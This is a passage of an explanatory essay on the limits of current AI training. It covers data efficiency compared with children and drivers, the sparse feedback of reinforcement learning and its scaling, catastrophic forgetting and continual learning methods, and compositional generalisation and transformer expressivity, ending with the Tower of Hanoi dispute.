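Children learn their language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), while LLMs typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Part of the difference arises because LLMs also learn some tax law, organic chemistry and a dozen programming languages, which children don't pick up from conversation at home. The ratio therefore overstates the gap for any single skill, although the gap is still large.

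In February 2026 LeCun told a summit in India that public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual information a child receives in four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The arithmetic is reasonable. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 58 million waking seconds in four years, so they would have to receive 1.7 million bytes per second, or a little under one byte per second for each of the roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves.

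The figure is much less convincing as a measure of what the child could learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier, which is why software can compress video so heavily. LeCun's own architecture is designed to discard most of the detail. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence. LeCun concludes that text alone can't produce human-level AI, but his comparison also weakens the complaint that deep learning needs far more data than people do, because if visual bytes count as experience, a four-year-old has already had about as much as an LLM trained on the whole public internet.

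Driving seems to offer a more direct comparison because people and machines learn the same skill. A writer in Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, about 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation.

That ratio is also too high. The learner had spent her childhood and teenage years seeing, moving around and guessing what other people were about to do. Waymo's total keeps growing because the cars are carrying passengers, so it is a poor estimate of the minimum they needed. A new driver only has to pass a test, while a company that removes the driver has to show that its cars can handle rare events. Even if these differences account for a factor of a thousand, which is a guess, the fleet has still needed over a hundred times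 as much practice as the learner.

### One bit per attempt

In pretraining, every token gives the model something to correct. Reinforcement learning on a task with a pass-or-fail check is much less generous, since the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and falls to 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 99% of the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two kinds of training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

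| Kind of training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

The scaling law supports the figure of 3 bits, since Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 equals 2.8 bits. But about 2.4 of those bits come from *E*, the unpredictability that no model can remove. A better model could still learn the remaining 0.4 bits or so per token, which is a few thousand times the figure for a 10,000-token attempt.

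Ord warned against reading too much into such ratios. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, developers can give partial credit for partial success, and knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) develops the last point. Imitating worked examples forces a model to absorb many bits, only a fraction of which matter for the task, whereas a reward singles out those that do. The paper suggests this is why reinforcement learning does better than imitation when training can change only a handful of parameters.

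*SRPO* (2026) describes a method that grades every token of an attempt, and reports that methods of this type match ordinary reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times fewer updates to the weights. That is a large reduction, but the factor is far smaller than the number of tokens in a long attempt, so counting bits of feedback exaggerates the practical disadvantage of ordinary reinforcement learning.

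Ord guesses that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the areas developers train for, but fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere than pretraining does. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, which became superhuman at individual Atari games, though training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, in contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose.

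### How reinforcement learning scales

More reinforcement learning does improve results, but people dispute how much compute the improvement takes. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, estimated the rates of improvement from graphs that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models. Letting the o1 model write 100 times as much while answering raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. The early gains added little to total compute because developers had started with very little reinforcement learning. Once this stage uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies total training compute by about 5.5.

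Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, since it consists of a few points on one company's graphs. It also mentions an experiment in which an improved algorithm more than doubled the slope, though with much less computation than OpenAI had used. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100, so his estimate depends heavily on which algorithm a developer uses. Models have also come to need fewer tokens for answers of a given quality. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million.

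Researchers have now fitted curves to reinforcement learning as well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used an S-shaped curve, in which the success rate rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling as computation increases. They report that their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. These published laws extrapolate much less far than those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both the S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted its results almost perfectly. Both forecast results reliably in mathematics up to about twice the computation already used, but less reliably in coding and planning.

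The main unknown is how high the ceiling is. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that finding it requires training long enough to get near it, which the researchers managed only with models of 20 million weights. In April 2026 Meta reported smooth, roughly logarithmic gains for its Muse Spark model, but Meta was describing its own product, and its graph showed performance on the training problems.

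The 2026 study of reasoning also found that a model's success after reinforcement learning closely tracks its loss at the end of pretraining. If this is true of large models, reinforcement learning cannot fully make up for a shortage of good text, because it builds on what the model learned from that text.

### What the comparisons leave out

It is partly right to say that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining for a child. As Transformer mentions, newborns prefer looking at patterns arranged like a face, and nobody taught them to. But the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits (three billion letters at 2 bits each), and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Ord's rough figure for GPT-4's weights is 5,000 times larger. Evolution must therefore have supplied something compact, such as a good learning rule and a few useful biases, and cannot have handed down anything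 like the contents of an LLM.

AI Impacts' inventory includes the argument that engineers cannot instil the innate knowledge intelligence requires. The small size of the genome makes that less plausible, because it limits how much innate knowledge people can have. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that knowledge, and researchers do not know what it is.

Another reply is that people learn by looking and acting. A child who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair is running an experiment, whereas an LLM in pretraining only reads about other people's experiments. Comparisons that count words or bytes leave out this difference. But Waymo's software learns from cars that act in the world and still needs an enormous amount of experience, so acting alone does not let a system learn from as little experience as people do. Networks trained on video may learn more from watching,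 a possibility that falls under the topic of world models.

A third reply is that pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model facing something new. Once trained, a model can improve at a task with only a few examples. With no examples in its prompt, Chinchilla correctly answered 43.6% of the questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It answered 58.5% correctly with five examples and 66.7% with ten, without any change to its weights.

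I find little wrong with that comparison, except that TruthfulQA is weak evidence for it.

The ten examples may have shown the model what sort of answer the test required without teaching it anything about the world. Anything it does learn from a prompt also disappears when the session ends.

### Training on a fixed supply

Developers have been trying to get more out of the text they have, since they cannot count on much more of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. At four bytes per token, LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes would make about 25 trillion tokens, well short of the 200 trillion in the Chinchilla example.

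The simplest remedy is to reuse the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit fades quickly. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, not much more than a child's hundred million words, with no limit on computation. With standard settings, too many passes or too many weights eventually raised the loss on new text, because the networks were memorizing their training data.

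Two old techniques helped a great deal. The first was weight decay, at up to about 30 times the usual strength. Loss then kept falling as models got larger, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which lowered the limit to 3.27 for models of 300 million weights. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit for averaging many larger models. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

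The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to unlimited computation, so no model achieved it. In a more practical test, which continued the training of an existing model on mathematical text, 4 billion tokens used in this way gave better results than 73 billion used in the ordinary way. Such large reductions from fairly simple changes suggest that developers had not tried very hard to use less data while it was plentiful. But the gap in data between LLMs and children is three or four powers of ten, and a factor of five is less than one.

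The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well language models learn from about as much language as a child receives. Entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version, and organizers compare the results on tests that concentrate on grammar. The first round drew more than 30 submissions. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes later versions that add pictures, several languages, or a larger model for the small one to interact with. Success would show that a network can learn grammar from that amount of language, but not that it could also acquire common sense. Small networks trained on ARC puzzles raise a similar question about how far efficiency on one kind of task extends to others.

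Developers can also generate training data. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, warn that training models on text from other models often leads to "model collapse", in which quality deteriorates. They propose generating examples from sources that a program can check. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, can supply unlimited theorems with correct proofs, and a database of medical facts can supply questions that require several steps. This works best where people have already written down the rules, which they have done more extensively in mathematics and programming than in other fields.

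### A barrier or a cost

For many skills, the gap is manageable because developers can train a model once and copy its weights to every user or car, while each new human driver has to learn from scratch. Where a program can check answers or simulate the consequences of actions, developers can also use computation to generate more training data, such as a million attempts at a proof.

The gap becomes closer to a barrier when experience is scarce and slow to gather. Ord quotes the programmer Steve Newman on training models to run month-long projects, where a pass-or-fail result would give one bit of information per month. Running thousands of projects at once would help only if there were thousands of realistic projects to run, and faster chips would not speed up a customer's response or a clinical trial. People need few attempts because they learn from what happens during each one, and current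 training makes poor use of that information.

The need for so much data is a limit of current training methods, and the evidence does not show that it applies to every network trained by gradient descent. The data savings that Kim and colleagues found came from ordinary deep learning, and a trained model can already use a few examples in its prompt. For work that depends on a particular company or patient, the model would also have to retain what it learned.

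## Learning after training ends

Developers freeze an LLM's weights before releasing it, so every new session starts from the same point. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that this was also true of AI agents.

### Why developers freeze the weights

One reason LLMs stop learning after training is quality control. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview with the two founders of the start-up Oak Lab, Sutton says that people correct an LLM during the last stages of training and then freeze it, which keeps its knowledge correct.

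The other reason is that further training tends to do damage. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), new data usually has too large or too small an effect on a trained network, for reasons that researchers do not understand well. Developers who want to add a lot of new information therefore tend to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data. For an LLM, this may cost millions of dollars each time.

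According to Fellous and colleagues, an LLM has only two time scales: a long pretraining and a fast response that doesn't change its weights. Animals also learn over the seconds, hours and years in between.

### Forgetting in a network with two weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, two weights and one output, *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and the target. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Task B is to output −1 for the input (1, 0). Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.25.

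On task A, the first output is 0, which is 2 too low. The slope of the loss is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4 for each weight, so gradient descent adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to both, and the network gets task A exactly right after one step. Training then switches to task B, where the output is 1, which is 2 too high. Gradient descent lowers *w*₁ by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards −1. It doesn't change *w*₂, because the second input is zero.

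| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After task A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One step into task B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps into task B | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After task B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Alternating between A and B | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

After training on task B, the network gives the same answer on task A as it did before any training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The weights −1 and 3 solve both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if the examples alternate. But nothing in task B indicates that *w*₂ should rise to make up for the fall in *w*₁.

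In replay, developers mix old examples into the new training data so that the model alternates between the two. This works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that a model has to rehearse more material as its experience grows. LLMs also go through several rounds of training, and they would have to rehearse examples from each.

### When a network stops learning

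A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. They paired its thousand categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well.

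On early tasks the networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In another experiment a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although the task had not changed.

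Inside these networks, many units had gone dormant or come to duplicate one another. The repair, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of each hidden unit's usefulness:

*u*(new) = 0.99 × *u*(old) + 0.01 × |*h*| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Here *h* is the unit's output. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if later layers give it little weight. Periodically, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt for a while because they would otherwise be replaced next. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. With this addition, the networks kept learning for as long as the experiments lasted.

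Dohare and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random element. On the ImageNet pairs, weight decay, which is not random, kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On a different set of pictures, a network that already used weight decay still ended up with 5% lower accuracy than one trained from scratch, while continual backpropagation closed the gap. Findings also differ on normalization, a standard way of keeping a layer's outputs in a steady range. Dohare and colleagues found that it made the loss of plasticity worse, whereas *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that one form of it helps.

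All of these networks were small, because a systematic study of LLMs would have cost too much. In another test, on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, networks with more units lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some. It is therefore unclear how soon an LLM that never stopped training would start to lose plasticity. Forgetting is the more immediate obstacle, since it can appear within a thousand updates.

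### The case that a general worker must learn on the job

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve. An LLM's suggestions got better after he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay during a session, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

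Patel compares the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt and leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes instructions based on what went wrong, and the next student has to read them and play Charlie Parker. However good the instructions become, nobody learns the saxophone this way. He thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

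Sutton goes further, arguing in Patel's summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* that no amount of scaling will let LLMs learn on the job. He expects that to take a new architecture, which will have no separate training phase and will make LLMs obsolete. Part of his reasoning, given in the interview with Sequoia Capital, is that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, so any fixed set of weights is a rough approximation. An agent has to keep refitting that approximation to whichever part of the world it is in. Javed, his co-founder, gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet.

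These arguments show that a general worker has to adapt, but not that the adaptation has to happen in the weights.

### Context, notes and retraining as substitutes

Developers could leave the weights unchanged and give the model a record of its experience. Amodei has suggested that learning from the context may be enough. If the work is mostly text, a context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of it at 30,000 tokens a day, which is longer than most people need to settle into a job. A model can also keep written notes or search a store of documents for material relevant to its task. The saxophone comparison is a weaker objection to a long context than to notes, because the context preserves every attempt in full.

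Patel replies that summaries lose what matters. Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic, shortens a long session to a summary when it runs out of room. In his experience, it would then often undo an improvement they had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects this to be worse outside programming, where less of the work is written down.

Developers could also retrain models frequently. A reply to Patel's essay by a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* describes developers adding a round of training on data from the job every week, and eventually every day. This changes the weights but uses existing methods.

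Researchers could test whether the substitutes are good enough by giving two copies of a model the same six months of work, one with long context and notes, the other with updates to its weights. The most revealing tasks would be those that require judgement that is hard to put into words, such as predicting which clip an audience will like, and those so unlike the earlier work that a search would not find the relevant note. The test would also need to show whether the first copy kept improving once its experience no longer fitted in the context. If the first copy did as well as the second on all of these, the choice between notes and weight updates would depend only on cost.

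The nearest published test is much smaller. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) gave models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and tested them on translation into English. An ordinary model did reasonably well when it had to learn one language from its context, but when it had to learn both, one after the other, its scores fell almost to the level it reached from pretraining alone. Something much like forgetting can therefore happen in context, even though no weights change. But these models were based on Llama 3, from 2024, and newer models handle long contexts better, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of context today.

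### Changing weights while the model reads

In test-time training, part of the network is a small memory with its own weights. After the model reads each chunk of text, gradient descent adjusts these weights so that the memory can reproduce the chunk, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Behrouz and colleagues compared a model of this kind with a standard transformer on eight tests of language and common sense, none of which measures forgetting. With 1.3 billion weights, the model averaged 55.6%, against 53.4% for the transformer. At about half that size, it did slightly worse than the transformer.

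Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues developed at Google, spreads the updates over several time scales. They point out that a transformer has only the two extremes, since its attention responds to every token and its feedforward layers, which hold most of its long-term knowledge, never change after training. Their design, called Hope, replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks hold new information briefly, while the slow ones retain it longer and can partly restore what the fast ones have lost.

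For the language test, the team tried versions of Hope with one, two and three extra levels of memory. More levels helped, and the version with three scored almost as well as the ordinary model had when it learned only one language. Hope also beat earlier methods at learning to sort text into a growing number of categories, such as 77 kinds of customer query to a bank.

Hope's new memory is a useful addition to attention, but it is a poor substitute when a task requires exact recall. When a version of Hope without attention had to find the right line among many similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a transformer. A version that kept attention scored 60.8%.

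Hope also includes a component that generates its own training targets and sets its own learning rate as it reads. A self-editing model would go further and write its own training material. Patel imagines a model that turns a general comment from its user into a set of practice problems and trains on them, though he thinks this would be very hard to get working across different kinds of task. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the obstacles are matters of degree. He said current models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's own podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. Neither offers a measurement of how much such a model would forget.

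### Updating a few weights at a time

The clearest figures on forgetting come from Lin and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta. They started with a 1.3-billion-weight model in which a table replaced one feedforward layer. The table has a million slots, each holding a vector, and each token uses only a few dozen to a hundred or so of them. New facts can therefore go into some slots without changing the rest.

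Updating every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work, such as handling grammar. The method therefore scores each slot by

(its share of all slot uses in the new material) × log [ (*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1) ]

*B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, here 1,000, and *b* is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 batches gets log(1001/1001) = 0, so training does not change it. A slot used in only nine gets log(1001/10), or about 4.6. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

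The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with many paraphrases of each, and updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots for each fact. Afterward, the model's score on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions unrelated to those facts, had fallen by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they instead trained all the weights of an ordinary model, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. With the sparse method, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the others.

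This is a large improvement, but the test was short. If every fact used different slots, 1,000 facts would take up half the table, so a system that learned for years would have to reuse slots. The experiment doesn't show what happens then. Recalling a fact is also easier than acquiring an editor's judgement. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes one practical difficulty by adding memory layers to pretrained models. It reports minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights severely damaged performance on school mathematics problems.

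### The argument for explicit memory

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Park (2026) argues that LLMs lack an entire kind of memory. Psychologists distinguish implicit memory, which covers habits and skills such as riding a bicycle, from explicit memory of facts and events. Implicit memory builds up through repetition, as the brain strengthens whatever led to a reward, while explicit memory can form after a single experience. Park says the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an event by activating a small, distinctive set of neurons, which keeps memories of similar events separate. It also links those neurons, so a cue such as the word "summer" can later bring back a whole day at the beach.

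LLM training resembles implicit learning because it is gradual, works by reducing errors, and spreads each lesson over many weights. Park concludes that scaling will not give LLMs long-term planning, symbolic reasoning or knowledge of their own thinking, because in people these depend on the hippocampus. He compares an LLM that correctly multiplies 17 by 6 to someone working an abacus by rote.

The comparison explains well why LLMs need so many repetitions, but the brain's use of the hippocampus for planning does not show that a machine needs a counterpart. Some of Park's own evidence also weakens his conclusion. He cites studies of patients with hippocampal damage who lost their memory for events but kept their general knowledge and normal language, so much explicit memory can survive without an intact hippocampus. A searchable store of notes also does much of what he asks for, since it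 records an event after one exposure and retrieves it from a cue. Park's paper sets out computational requirements for an artificial explicit memory, so it has no forgetting rate to compare with the others. The sparse memory layers come fairly close to what he describes, since they store each fact in a few distinctive places.

### What companies have released

Commercial systems mostly rely on long contexts and saved notes. Javed mentioned two exceptions, the Tab and Composer models of the programming tool Cursor. As he understands it, the company gathers data from many users and makes one update for everybody. Pooling the data limits forgetting, because no single user's habits dominate the update, but it also prevents customers from teaching the model something particular to their own work. Patel sees an advantage in pooling, since a model that combined what all its copies had learned could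 learn nearly every job.

Jessy Lin, first author on the sparse-update work, has since co-founded Engram, a start-up that describes its models on its website as "always training". She and her co-founder discuss this in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that a large laboratory would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

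### What carries over

Nearly all of these methods keep the representations that pretraining produced. Behrouz and colleagues built the Hope models for their language test by copying Llama's feedforward layers into the new blocks, then training on another 15 billion tokens. Sparse updates change only the memory table. Notes and retrieval change no weights and depend entirely on the network's existing ability to interpret text.

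Sutton and Javed are the exception. They want each weight to have its own learning rate, which the system would learn along with everything else, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. Javed says that nobody could add this to an existing model, because the network has to learn from the beginning how to learn. The result would still be a deep network trained by backpropagation, with some random renewal of its units. Sutton expects that once such an agent exists, people will copy it and let the copies keep learning.

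## Following rules and recombining known parts

A system that keeps learning also has to combine what it learns with what it already knows. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks cannot explain how people do this. The paper is the oldest work AI Impacts cites under "compositionality", and researchers have since run many experiments in response to it.

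### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Nobody who learns English understands only one of the two sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. If thoughts consist of symbols arranged by rules, both thoughts use the same three parts and the same rule, so a mind that can form one can form the other. But a network could have one pattern of activity for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated pattern for "Mary loves John". Its architecture would allow it to have one without the other.

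A network can learn to be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that its systematicity would then be an accident of the training examples, whereas in people it seems to come with being able to think at all. They also argued that a network designed to guarantee systematicity would just be a way of building a symbol system out of units and weights.

The argument has some force about the human mind. It matters less for AI, because a machine that reliably recombines ideas is useful even if its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably trained networks do this, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence from the first thirty years as inconclusive.

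### A language with thirteen words

The best-known experiment is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni designed to control exactly which combinations a network had seen (*Generalization without Systematicity*, 2017). The network reads a command in simplified English and writes out the actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the right answer is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the leading design in machine translation.

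| Commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random selection of unseen commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1.2% |

In one test, a neural network had practised "jump" thousands of times and learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but it could not carry out "jump twice". It did better with "turn left" because it had seen that action in many other commands, such as "walk left".

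The learned representations help to explain the failure. The network's vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine of 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15 with it. Words get similar vectors when they appear in similar contexts, and "jump" had appeared only by itself. Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers for much the same reason.

Adding a few examples helped, though slowly. When training included 8 combinations with "jump", the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A person who had grasped the rule would need no such examples. Some of the mistakes were also very odd. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

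A fair objection is that the network had no evidence that jumping was the same sort of thing as walking. Lake and Baroni accepted that the test might be too opaque in this respect, and *Jump to better conclusions* argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore used new arrangements of words that the network already knew well, such as "jump around right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks behaved more systematically on this test but still did not learn the rules. It also reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made errors with no clear pattern.

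### Practising recombination

The remedy Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 was to train a network in many small environments with similar rules, so that it learns to look for the rules. They tested this in 2023 in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*). Each training episode gave words new meanings. The network, an ordinary transformer, saw a few instructions with their correct outputs and then had to carry out an instruction that combined the words in a new way. Memorizing the meanings didn't help in later episodes, but the skill of combining words did.

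A network trained in this way had an error rate below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test. It also learned an invented language from a handful of examples about as well as people did, and made some of the same mistakes. It still failed when the answer had to be longer than those it had practised.

Lake and Baroni's result is good evidence against the strongest reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the network had no built-in symbols or rules. It leaves open how far the skill extends beyond the kind of episode they designed. LLMs may get some similar practice from ordinary text, which often introduces a new term and then uses it, but nobody chose that text to teach recombination.

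*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple, examined the same question in LLMs, using school arithmetic. The researchers turned word problems from a popular test into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The required reasoning stayed the same, yet scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. In a harder test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Scores dropped by up to 65%, although OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost far less.

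Changing the numbers is a cleaner test than the kiwi problem, which also measures whether a model allows for trick questions, because a number in a school exercise nearly always matters. All of these models are now at least two years old.

### What one pass can compute

Theory gives a more general reason to expect trouble with rules that apply many times in a row. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once to produce each token, however long the input is. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but a longer input doesn't increase the number of steps that can depend on one another.

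William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a shallow circuit can reproduce anything a transformer computes in a single pass. The circuit consists of simple gates, some of which output the majority value of their inputs. It has a fixed number of layers, but the number of gates can grow as a fixed power of the input's length.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a long list of swaps to perform. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow the swaps one at a time. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can solve it in a single pass either, even with wider layers.

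The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit, and that the precision of the numbers inside the network rises only with the logarithm of the input's length. It also relies on the belief about circuits, which is unproven. For any particular list length, a network with enough layers could succeed.

The bound no longer applies in the same way once the model can write before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so the number of dependent steps grows with the length of the text. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after each swap, which is an easy update. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that the gain depends on how long this scratchpad can be. A scratchpad that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length adds little, but one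 that grows in proportion to the input is enough to track the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation.

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the single-pass limit has little bearing on them, and even less on a system that can run programs. But the positive result shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a trained model may make mistakes in the intermediate steps.

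### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models could carry out long procedures, using four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of *n* pieces, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two were a river-crossing puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle.

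The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles. Their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and puzzle. Near that point, the models also began to write less while reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made hardly any difference.

Claude could reliably solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing examples are rare on the web. The contrast is perhaps their best evidence that familiarity with a puzzle matters more than the difficulty of its rule.

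Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. One of its objections was plainly correct, since the river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, and the Apple team had marked models as failing those cases. The team has since removed them, and points out that models were already failing with three pairs.

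Lawsen also argued that models stopped because their answers were getting too long. But at about ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models chose to cut their answers short. That doesn't fit the errors very well, because cutting an answer short would only leave out moves, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

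The most interesting objection was about what the puzzle measures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and they compare the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration. They have a point about the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is in many textbooks. Still, a model that can state the rule but makes a mistake while applying it 255 times has trouble with execution, which is a different weakness from lacking the rule.

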